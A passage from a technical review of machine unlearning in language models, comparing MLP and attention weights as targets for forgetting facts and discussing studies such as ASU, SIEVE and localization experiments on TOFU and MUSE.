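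Models may use attention differently to recite long passages than to recall single facts. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr et al., 2024) studied how a model recites whole paragraphs of its training data, and identified a low-layer attention head that seemed especially involved and attended mainly to rare, distinctive tokens. The paper also found that memorisation was spread over several layers and components, so the head is probably only part of the mechanism. The model could be using rare tokens to recognise a passage, in which case the head would help to look up the text without storing it.

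### When an edited fact comes back

Model editing offers a more direct test. If an MLP edit replaces a fact and the old answer later returns, researchers can test which module brought it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. For example, they used ROME to change the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the prompt.

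Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one above. After ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in 55%, 62% and 38% of these tests respectively, although every edit had succeeded on the original prompt. For AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, the figures were 73%, 68% and 35%. They selected test cases that fit their definition of superficial editing, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary edit would fail.

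To find the source of the old answer, they ran the edited model with and without the opening text and copied hidden states from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying states at the last subject token had an effect in early layers, mostly making the new answer less likely. Copying states at the final token had an effect in late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one.

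Xie and colleagues then compared the input and output of each MLP and each O matrix at the final token, using the unembedding matrix to convert both into probabilities. Every MLP lowered the probability of the old answer, while some late attention layers raised it considerably. The old answer also ranked below the new one at the subject token in the early layers, so it doesn't seem to have come from the enrichment step.

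They trace the effect to particular heads in later layers. They report that certain left singular vectors of these heads' O matrices (output directions like the $u_i$ above) encode the old knowledge and help cause its return. They also found that the return of information in unlearned models correlated strongly with specific heads and singular vectors.

However, copying is a simpler explanation for part of this. All three kinds of opening text supply the old answer, so a late head could be copying "Biden" from the prompt without storing anything about presidents. Copying would also raise the old answer's probability in late attention layers and leave the subject token without the old answer. A prompt that mentioned a third name could help separate the two explanations, because a model that was only copying would tend to give that name instead. The experiments do show that late attention can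 outweigh an MLP edit that had looked complete, which is a problem for MLP-only methods under either explanation, but they are weaker evidence that those heads store the old fact.

### Attention Smoothing

The retrieval argument doesn't depend on this evidence about storage. Its best-developed example is Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), which Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* as a way to make a model forget facts without making it produce gibberish. ASU makes a copy of the model that is bad at retrieving facts, then trains the original to imitate the copy on the forget set.

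The copy, which they call the forget-teacher, has exactly the same weights as the original. The only change is a temperature $\tau$ in the softmax of every attention head:

$$a_{ts}(\tau) = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_s / (\tau\sqrt{d_h})\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_r / (\tau\sqrt{d_h})\right)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is ordinary attention. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores, so the head spreads its attention more evenly. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 2 and 1 before the softmax. Ordinary attention gives them shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. At $\tau = 2.3$, the value used for TOFU, the shares are about 59%, 25% and 16%. As $\tau$ grows without limit, each share approaches a third, and the head can no longer pick out the subject's name.

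This would be useless if it damaged all of the model's language equally, so Zare Zade and colleagues tested whether it affects facts more than grammar. They had GPT-4o mark the tokens in the TOFU answers that carried facts, such as an author's name, and treated the rest, such as "is" and "the", as function tokens. They then ran the questions and answers through the teacher at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the probability of the correct factual tokens fell much faster than that of the correct function tokens.

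They also offer a proof that a suitable range of temperatures exists, but it doesn't add much. They derive a minimum temperature for forgetting and a maximum for fluency, but their assumptions allow the minimum to be higher than the maximum, in which case no temperature is suitable. The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the experiment.

Training uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same:

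$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_\tau}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)\right] + \ell_r(D_r;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_\tau$ is the frozen teacher, $\theta$ is the model in training, $T$ is the length of the answer and $\ell_r$ is an ordinary retain loss. Unlike gradient ascent, this objective has a natural stopping point, because the forget loss reaches zero when the model behaves like its teacher. The finished model runs at the normal temperature, so its weights must change to reproduce the effect of blurred attention.

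On TOFU, they scored utility and forgetting as averages of several measures, where higher is better for both. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after unlearning 10% of the authors:

| Method | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.85 | 3.19 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 56.58 | 73.04 |
| Training to refuse, with a penalty for refusing retained questions | 74.24 | 61.27 |
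| Pushing predictions towards a uniform distribution | 73.84 | 44.29 |
| ASU | 73.82 | 78.72 |
| ASU, smoothing only layers 6 to 8 in the teacher | 71.64 | 77.14 |

ASU has the best combination, but the forgetting score rewards varied, readable output as well as the absence of the fact. The method that pushes predictions towards uniform scored badly almost entirely because its answers were repetitive, even though it left the correct answer with a probability of about 1%, compared with 13% for ASU. Refusal training produced answers that rarely overlapped with the correct ones, but the correct answer still had a probability of 69%. ASU's answers are fluent and false. When asked to name an author born in Astana on a given date, the model invented a "Yevgeny Grinch".

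Smoothing three early layers is nearly as effective as smoothing all of them (last row). Zare Zade and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that shallow layers store factual knowledge. Another possible explanation is that early attention has to assemble the subject's name from its separate tokens before any MLP can recognise it. Smoothing would then prevent the lookup wherever the fact was stored.

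MUSE tests the removal of copyrighted text. Researchers fine-tune a model on news articles or books and then unlearn some of them. They can compare the result with a model that they fine-tuned only on the retained texts. The scores below measure how much a model's output overlaps with the original passages (verbatim) or with correct answers to questions about them (knowledge):

| Model | News: verbatim | News: forget-set knowledge | News: retained knowledge | Books: verbatim | Books: forget-set knowledge | Books: retained knowledge |
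|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned without the forget set | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 |
| ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |

ASU almost stopped the model from reciting the texts and kept slightly more retained knowledge than NPO. However, the model could still answer many more questions about the news articles than a model that had never seen those articles (46.8 against 32.8).

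The evidence that ASU preserves general ability is mixed. When Zare Zade and colleagues used it to make LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct forget real people, it preserved knowledge about comparable people better than any of the other methods, and accuracy on MMLU fell by only about one point. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.5% to between 64% and 69%, depending on the retain loss, while refusal training kept it at 73% or above. Solving these problems requires picking the right numbers out of the question, which blurred attention seems likely to make harder. NPO lost about as much accuracy, though, so the cause may be something else.

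The weights ASU changes are a separate matter from how it builds its teacher. For TOFU and MUSE, Zare Zade and colleagues describe no freezing of MLP or attention modules, so training can change the weights of both. ASU is therefore unconstrained in which weights it updates, although its name suggests an attention method.

Their WMDP version trains the model's hidden states at layer 7 to match the smoothed teacher's, and it updates only the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7. In Zephyr-7B it lowered biology accuracy from 64.3% to 32.1% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.8% to 31.7%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.5%. RMU forgot slightly more and lost slightly more utility. So changing MLP weights alone could reproduce much of what smoothed attention does to the hidden states. These experiments support disrupting retrieval as a training goal, but they don't show that attention weights are the right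 ones to change to achieve it.

### SIEVE

*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) targets only attention weights in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It aims to make a model forget some facts about a person and keep others, even when questions about both come with the same photograph. The forget set covers birthplace, occupation, date of birth, salary, residence and medical information, while the model must retain attributes such as education, height and hobbies.

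SIEVE acts on the vectors $v_s = W_V x_s$, which hold what each position has to offer the attention heads. Writing $\mathbf{v}^{(\ell)}$ for all these vectors at layer $\ell$, and $n$ for the number of layers, it alternates between two losses:

$$\text{forget:}\quad -L(D_f) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{v}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{retain:}\quad L(D_r) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{v}^{(\ell)} - \mathbf{v}^{(\ell)}_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

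The forget loss combines gradient ascent with a penalty that pushes the vectors towards zero, so that attention has no information to pass on. The retain loss combines ordinary training with a penalty for moving the vectors away from those of the original model. The structure resembles RMU's, except that the forget target is zero instead of a random vector.

Goh and colleagues train only the V matrices of the language decoder. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix. The Q, K, O and MLP matrices stay unchanged.

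On LLaVA-1.5-7B with photographs, SIEVE lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 69.7% to 20.1% on the forget set and from 43.8% to 39.2% on retained questions. MMUnlearner, the competing method that did best on forgetting, lowered accuracy to 36.6% on the forget set and 37.2% on retained questions. SIEVE did less well on text-only questions, where its score for free-form answers on the retain set fell from 0.625 to 0.418, below all four competing methods.

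These results required both gradient ascent and the suppression of $v_s$. In ablations by Goh and colleagues, forget-set accuracy was 64.4% with suppression alone, 57.4% with gradient ascent alone, and 20.1% with both. Removing the penalty that preserves the vectors on retained questions made the model forget more, but it cut retained accuracy to 18.5%. The facts to forget and the facts to keep share the same images, which may be why suppression has to stay weak enough to spare the retained ones.

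They also compared SIEVE with a version that suppresses the keys $k_s$ instead. If every key were zero, every score before the softmax would be zero, and the head would attend equally to all positions. This is also what the ASU teacher would do at an infinite temperature. Key suppression therefore disrupts where a head reads, while SIEVE reduces what it can carry. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B with photographs:

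| Measure | Before unlearning | Key suppression | SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, multiple choice (lower is better) | 69.67 | 21.13 | 20.06 |
| Forget set, fill in the blank (lower is better) | 28.18 | 9.12 | 15.55 |
| Forgotten facts with reworded questions and altered photographs, fill in the blank (lower is better) | 21.33 | 21.32 | 9.67 |
| Retain set, multiple choice (higher is better) | 43.75 | 34.32 | 39.20 |
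| Retain set, fill in the blank (higher is better) | 29.59 | 5.51 | 27.95 |

Both versions cause forgetting, but key suppression removes most of the model's ability to fill in the blanks on retained facts. It also doesn't help on that task when someone rewords the question and alters the photograph. Within attention, V therefore looks like a better target than K, although this is one comparison on one model. Goh and colleagues didn't train MLP weights with SIEVE's losses, so we can't tell whether V is a better target than the MLPs.

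### Does blocked retrieval leave the fact in place?

One objection to targeting attention weights is that blocking retrieval of a fact leaves the fact in the model. How much this matters depends on what kind of access people have. If they can only send prompts, a block that holds for every prompt is nearly as good as removal, but people who can download the weights can try to repair the block.

Zare Zade and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, and they don't test whether further training brings the knowledge back. Their closest argument is that existing methods fail because associations left in the attention weights still let the model retrieve unwanted facts. That is a reason to disrupt retrieval as well as storage, but it doesn't show that disrupting retrieval is sufficient. Since their TOFU and MUSE runs can alter any weight, they may have erased some of the stored facts,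 but we can't tell from low benchmark scores whether this happened.

Goh and colleagues reply that if an unlearning method changes only the attention pattern, the content in $v_s$ is still there, and an attacker who sets the pattern by hand can read it out again. If the method shrinks $v_s$ itself, no attention pattern can restore the original vector. They illustrate this with a toy example and a case study, and acknowledge that the toy example doesn't by itself establish robustness to such attacks. They treat $v_s$ as a place to intervene, without assuming that the information is stored only there.

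The reply works against someone who can manipulate only the attention pattern, but not against someone who can change the V matrices. SIEVE changes only those matrices, so putting the originals back would restore the original model exactly, including everything its MLPs had stored. An attacker without the originals could try to relearn them with a little training. Goh and colleagues leave stronger tests of what remains recoverable to future work.

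## The case that no module type is the required target

A third view is that unlearning doesn't require training either MLP or attention weights in particular. The arguments for each depend on the assumption that the place where a model stores or retrieves a fact is the place to train to remove it. But a large model has billions of weights, and many different sets of changes to them could have the same effect on its answers. If so, knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't settle which weights to train.

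### Edits away from the apparent storage site

The evidence for this view began with model editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring only MLP outputs. Meng and colleagues had chosen which layers to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead tested, for each fact, whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had shown a strong effect. They used ROME to write in a false answer at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and at eight other depths.

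The tracing effect did not predict edit success. The correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of this result comes from how well ROME works. It achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to predict. A separate experiment avoids this problem and is closer to unlearning. Hase and colleagues lowered the probability of the true answer for 489 facts without inserting a new answer. When they did this by fine-tuning a single MLP layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3% of the variation, and tracing results explained only 0.3 percentage points of the remaining 35.7%.

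They suggest that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contributed. On this hypothesis, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Their experiments support the hypothesis for MLP layers at different depths. They didn't edit attention weights, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that editing research still predominantly targets MLP layers.

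The closest parallel for attention heads is *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), which studied how truthfully a 7-billion-parameter model answers questions. An earlier method picked the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch instead trained small corrections to the O matrices of each set of heads. Training random heads then often worked as well as training the selected heads or all heads. When they tested 24 heads one at a time, five matched the result of training all heads.

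The experiment involved truthfulness, which isn't a stored fact, and it didn't make the model forget anything. But it does show that a component can look special only because the edit works better on it than on other components.

### Localised and random value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined the question through unlearning experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, then tried to make the models unlearn 10% of the dataset's fictitious authors.

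Comparing unlearning methods at a single stopping point can mislead, because one run may simply have gone further than another, forgetting more and damaging more. Lee and colleagues therefore blend the weights of the original model $\theta_o$ with those of the unlearned model $\theta$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models that have forgotten more and more. Two scores are calculated from this series.

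AUES, the area under the extraction strength curve, covers the whole series. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. Lee and colleagues' curve plots forgetting (1 minus extraction strength on the forget set) against retention (extraction strength on the retain set).

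MU95 is the result of TOFU's statistical test when utility has fallen to 95% of its original value, so it compares methods at the same utility. The test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. The scores are negative, as logarithms of a p-value would be. Higher is better for both measures, so an MU95 closer to zero is better.

They first tested three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. Activations scores each MLP neuron by the size of its coefficient and the length of its value vector. MemFlex looks for places where the gradients on the forget set and the retain set point in different directions. The third is WAGLE, the method by Jia and colleagues, which estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and to retention. Lee and colleagues used each method to rank the MLP value vectors, trained only the top 10% with NPO, and compared the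 results with training a random 10%:

| Value vectors trained | LLaMA: AUES | LLaMA: MU95 | OLMo: AUES | OLMo: MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random choice had the best score in every column. This isn't quite a fair test of MemFlex and WAGLE, because Lee and colleagues had to adapt them to score whole value vectors. But when they ran WAGLE in its original form on LLaMA, choosing 80% of individual weights, it still did slightly worse than a random 80% on AUES (0.532 against 0.536) and clearly worse on MU95 (−13.54 against −11.40).

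This may mean that the methods are bad at finding the right weights, or that no right weights exist.

### Unlearning where the knowledge is known to be

To separate these readings, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the forget set was stored.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, with all weights free to change. This model, $\theta_r$, has never seen the forget set, so it shows what perfect unlearning would produce.
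2. They picked a random 10% of all MLP value vectors as the target region and trained $\theta_r$ on the forget set, updating only those vectors.
3. They picked another random 10% from outside the target region. They then unlearned the forget set twice, once updating only the target region (the oracle run) and once updating only the other region (the random run).

If knowing where the knowledge is stored helps unlearning, the oracle run should perform better. The comparison was repeated over five random seeds with four losses: NPO, RMU, a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about (WGA), and direct preference optimization (DPO) with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

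| Model and loss | AUES: random | AUES: oracle | p | MU95: random | MU95: oracle | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
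| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The oracle run is ahead in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about what chance would give, and no p-value is below 0.3. Five seeds can't prove that two regions are equally good, but switching region changes the mean AUES by at most 0.007, whereas switching from the worst loss to the best changes it by about 0.13 on LLaMA and 0.20 on OLMo. A smaller run on LUME, a set of synthetic personal records, gave 0.473 for the random region and 0.482 for the oracle (p = 0.44).

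However, forgetting was incomplete in all of these runs at 95% utility. If the MU95 scores are logarithms, even the best mean, −8.56, corresponds to a p-value below 0.001, so TOFU's test could still easily distinguish the model from one never trained on the forget set. The experiment therefore compares the two regions at incomplete forgetting, and the oracle region might still have an advantage with a method that comes closer to complete removal.

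### Why another region can do the job

The four losses act on the model's outputs or on one layer's hidden states, and don't specify what any particular value vector should become. To test whether this was hiding an advantage for the oracle region, Lee and colleagues replaced the loss on LLaMA with one that directly minimises the distance between each MLP's output and that of the same MLP in $\theta_r$. Training a random region reproduced those outputs about as well as training the region that held the forget set.

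This is less strange than it sounds, because an MLP's output is a sum over neurons. Suppose that learning the forget set changed the value vectors in the target region $T$ by amounts $\delta_i$. To cancel the effect from another region $R$, training needs changes $\epsilon_j$ such that, for every input $x$ that matters,

$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j(x)\,\epsilon_j = -\sum_{i \in T} m_i(x)\,\delta_i$$

These equations are linear in the $\epsilon_j$. If $R$ has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the coefficients on those inputs are linearly independent, an exact solution exists. With more inputs than neurons, training can usually reach only an approximate solution.

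The toy MLP used earlier to explain key-value memories gives an example of such a solution. Neuron 1 added (6, 0, 0) to the stream, which made "900" the most likely answer, and neuron 2 added (0, 1, 1). Setting neuron 1's value vector to zero removed the answer. Changing neuron 2's value vector to (−6, 1, 1) has the same effect on that input, because the −6 cancels the 6. But neuron 1 still holds "900" and will produce it on any input that activates neuron 1 without neuron 2. Neuron 2 also now pushes the output away from "900" on inputs that activate it alone, which it did not do before.

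The random runs in the experiment by Lee and colleagues never touch the value vectors that hold the forget set, so the injected changes remain, and anyone who could undo the later changes would recover the answers. Extraction strength and TOFU's test measure only the model's behavior. The experiment thus shows that many sets of MLP value vectors can produce similar forgetting in the model's outputs, but not that they remove the knowledge equally well.

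### Evidence that location matters

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on synthetic people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the weights, scattered over attention and MLP matrices. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set.

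Boglioni and colleagues' oracle method applies gradient difference only to the weights that hold the forget groups. On email addresses in the 1B model, it reduced the share of answer tokens the model got right to 1.6%, against 17.7% for SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Both left the retained records intact. On the 7B model, MMLU fell by 1.5 points with the oracle and by 28.8 with SimNPO. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's records and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten records. The oracle models leaked the fewest email addresses, though SimNPO resisted this attack equally well on phone and licence numbers.

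The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Boglioni and colleagues compared their oracle with SimNPO and two methods that try to locate the knowledge first, but not with gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, so the loss, the small number of trained weights or the location could each have produced the advantage. They also stored the retained and forgotten records in different weights, so the oracle couldn't directly overwrite the retained records. In Lee and colleagues' models, retained knowledge could be anywhere, including in the target region.

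Later work leaves the matter open. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately located injected knowledge, but its location didn't predict the better place to intervene. The best weights to train also depended on the loss and the kind of personal data. By contrast, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that MLP layers chosen by causal tracing and other tests were important for making image-and-text models forget particular people without a retain set, though it acknowledges that tracing scores don't necessarily predict the best layer to edit.

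### Testing the view across module types

Lee and colleagues assumed from earlier work that MLPs are the main store of knowledge, and they acknowledge that they didn't consider attention. They drew both of their regions at random from the MLP value vectors of the whole model, so both regions span all depths. Substituting one region for the other should be easiest in this case, because both contain the same kind of weight. An attention head has different inputs and no neurons to switch on and off, so their comparison doesn't show whether a head could substitute for an MLP.

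Another limit, which they also acknowledge, is that the confinement is artificial, since ordinary training doesn't restrict a fact to 10% of the value vectors. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied where fine-tuning puts new facts, using invented film casts. They copied chosen matrices from a model that had learned the facts into one that had learned only the sentence format. In Gemma and Llama 3 models, copying the O matrices and the MLPs at the final token nearly matched copying all of the attention and MLP weights there, and leaving out the O matrices lowered accuracy considerably. They also found that models can retrieve such a fact while processing the person's name or just before answering, and that either route is sometimes enough. If a fact uses both routes, changes that block one may leave the other working.

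An equivalent test across module types would start with two copies of a model fine-tuned on the retain set. One copy would learn the forget set with only some attention heads trainable, and the other with only some MLP neurons trainable. Researchers would then unlearn the forget set from each copy twice, once in the module type that stores it and once in the other, using the same loss and the same depths. If the best target is wherever the forget set is stored, unlearning should work best in attention for the first copy and in the MLPs for the second. If one module type is simply the better target, unlearning there should work better in both copies. If either module type is an equally good target, all four runs should give about the same results.

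In such a test, the copies should know the forget set equally well, even if this takes more attention weights, because attention stored fewer bits per parameter in the small models of Dong and colleagues. Each run would need its own learning rate, because a poorly tuned edit can make a good location look bad. A third copy trained on the forget set with all its weights would show whether the result depends on confinement, and a relearning attack would test for knowledge that the outputs don't reveal. Confining facts to whole heads and neurons seems feasible, since Boglioni and colleagues tried it and found no significant difference in memorisation. But each of their masks mixed heads with neurons, so they didn't test whether attention alone could hold the data.

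Even without that test, four questions help to decide between the three views. The first is where the updates go when every weight can change. The second is which of those updates cause the forgetting, since large updates may not matter. Researchers can study this by restoring the original weights of one module type. The third is what happens when researchers train only one module type. The MLP view predicts that training attention alone will leave facts recoverable, the attention view predicts that training MLPs alone will miss some facts, and the view that neither is required predicts that either can work. The fourth is whether the forgetting survives further training, since two models that give the same answers may differ in how much they still store.

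## How unconstrained unlearning divides its updates between MLP and attention weights

Unconstrained unlearning can change every weight, so subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones shows where training changed the model. Most of the change would probably fall in MLP weights if MLPs store the facts, and a good part should fall in the attention weights Q, K, V and O if attention stores or retrieves them. These changes are harder to interpret than to compute, because "most of the change" can mean several things and an MLP has far more weights than the attention layer next to it.

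### Four measures of change

Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $N$ entries before unlearning, $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, and $\Delta = W' - W$. Four measures are useful:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \cos(W, W') = \frac{\sum_i W_i W'_i}{\lVert W \rVert_F\, \lVert W' \rVert_F}$$

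The Frobenius norm of the update measures the total change. Squared norms add up across matrices, so they give the share of the squared update that falls in the MLPs. The relative change divides the update's norm by the original matrix's norm. Dividing the update's norm by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, gives the typical change in a single weight. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the old and new matrices, and it equals 1 whenever they differ only in scale.

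These measures can rank the two module types differently. One block of LLaMA-2-7B has about 135 million MLP weights and 67 million attention weights. In a hypothetical update to this block, a typical MLP weight has size 0.020 and moves by 0.0010 in a direction unrelated to its old value, while a typical attention weight has size 0.010 and all attention weights shrink by 12%.

| Measure | MLP | Attention | Larger change |
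|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 11.6 | 9.8 | MLP |
| Relative change | 5% | 12% | Attention |
| Change per weight | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | Attention |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9988 | 1.0000 | MLP |

The MLPs would account for 58% of the squared update here but hold 67% of the block's weights, so the mean squared update per weight would be smaller in the MLPs than in the block as a whole. The 58% share therefore doesn't support the view that MLPs store the facts.

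Cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. A relative change of about 4.5%, if perpendicular to the old weights, still gives a similarity of 0.999. Hong and colleagues found similarities above 0.999 for the normalisation parameters and the unembedding matrix, which rules out large changes there, but these parameters could still have changed nearly as much, in relative terms, as the MLP weights in this example.

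### How much falls in the MLPs by size alone

Each of LLaMA-2-7B's three MLP matrices is 4,096 by 11,008, the dimensions that Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, use to estimate the cost of their unlearning method. Its four attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Llama-3.1-8B has the same width but more neurons, 14,336 per MLP. Its 32 attention heads also share eight sets of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention, which makes K and V a quarter of the size. In millions of weights per block:

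| Matrix | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| K | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| V | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| O | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| All attention | 67.1 | 41.9 |
| Up, gate and down projections (each) | 45.1 | 58.7 |
| All MLP | 135.3 | 176.2 |
| MLP share of the block | 66.8% | 80.8% |

Both models have 32 blocks. Including the embedding and unembedding matrices, they have 6.7 and 8.0 billion weights. A method that trains only V, as SIEVE does, would update about 8% of a block's weights in the older model and 2% in the newer one.

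The connection between these counts and the size of an update comes from the optimiser. Adam and its variant AdamW are common choices for fine-tuning, and Jia and colleagues use AdamW by default in their unlearning experiments. Adam changes a weight at step $t$ by

$$\Delta_t = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. At the first step $\hat m$ is the gradient $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g^2$. The change is therefore $-\eta\, g/(|g| + \epsilon)$, which is almost exactly $\eta$ in one direction or the other. The size of the gradient cancels out unless it is close to $\epsilon$.

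If each of $N$ weights moves by $\eta$, the Frobenius norm of the update is $\eta\sqrt{N}$. In a block of LLaMA-2-7B, this norm is about $11{,}630\,\eta$ for the MLP and $8{,}192\,\eta$ for attention, so the MLP accounts for 67% of the squared norm, the same as its share of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP's share is 81%. The first step of unlearning will split this way regardless of what the forget set contains or where the model stores it.

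The MLPs' raw share of the update is hard to interpret because the ratio of MLP to attention weights differs between models. An 80% share of the squared update would be notable for LLaMA-2-7B but ordinary for Llama-3.1-8B. For the attention update to match the MLP update in Frobenius norm, attention weights would have to move 1.42 times as far on average as MLP weights in LLaMA-2-7B and 2.05 times as far in Llama-3.1-8B.

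After the first step, the MLP and attention shares of the update can drift away from the baseline. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, and the steps add up. If the sign changes at random, most of the steps cancel, and the total movement grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains its comparison methods for 10 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with batches of 32. For the 10% split of TOFU, which has 400 questions to forget, that is about 130 steps. Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient could then move by about 0.0013, and one with a random gradient by about 0.0001.

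If all attention weights had steady gradients and all MLP weights had random ones, the MLPs' share of the squared update in LLaMA-2-7B would drop from the 67% baseline to under 2%. In the opposite case, it would exceed 99%. A large departure from the baseline would therefore mostly indicate that the gradients for one kind of weight were more consistent across training examples. That could happen because those weights hold the facts being unlearned, or because they affect every answer in the same way.

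LoRA changes the baseline. Its correction to each matrix has the form $AB^\top$, where $A$ is $d$ by $r$, $B$ is $k$ by $r$, and the rank $r$ is small. The optimiser updates the $(d+k)r$ entries of $A$ and $B$ instead of the $dk$ entries of the full matrix. If every matrix in the block gets a correction of rank $r$, MLPs have 58% of the trainable entries in LLaMA-2-7B and 67.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Gradients and plain gradient descent

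Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so size doesn't cancel. For a matrix that computes $y_t = W x_t$ at each token position $t$, the gradient of a loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t e_t\, x_t^\top, \qquad e_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the matrix, and the error $e_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For a single position, the Frobenius norm of the matrix's gradient is the length of the error times the length of the input, so a matrix doesn't get a larger update just because it has more entries.

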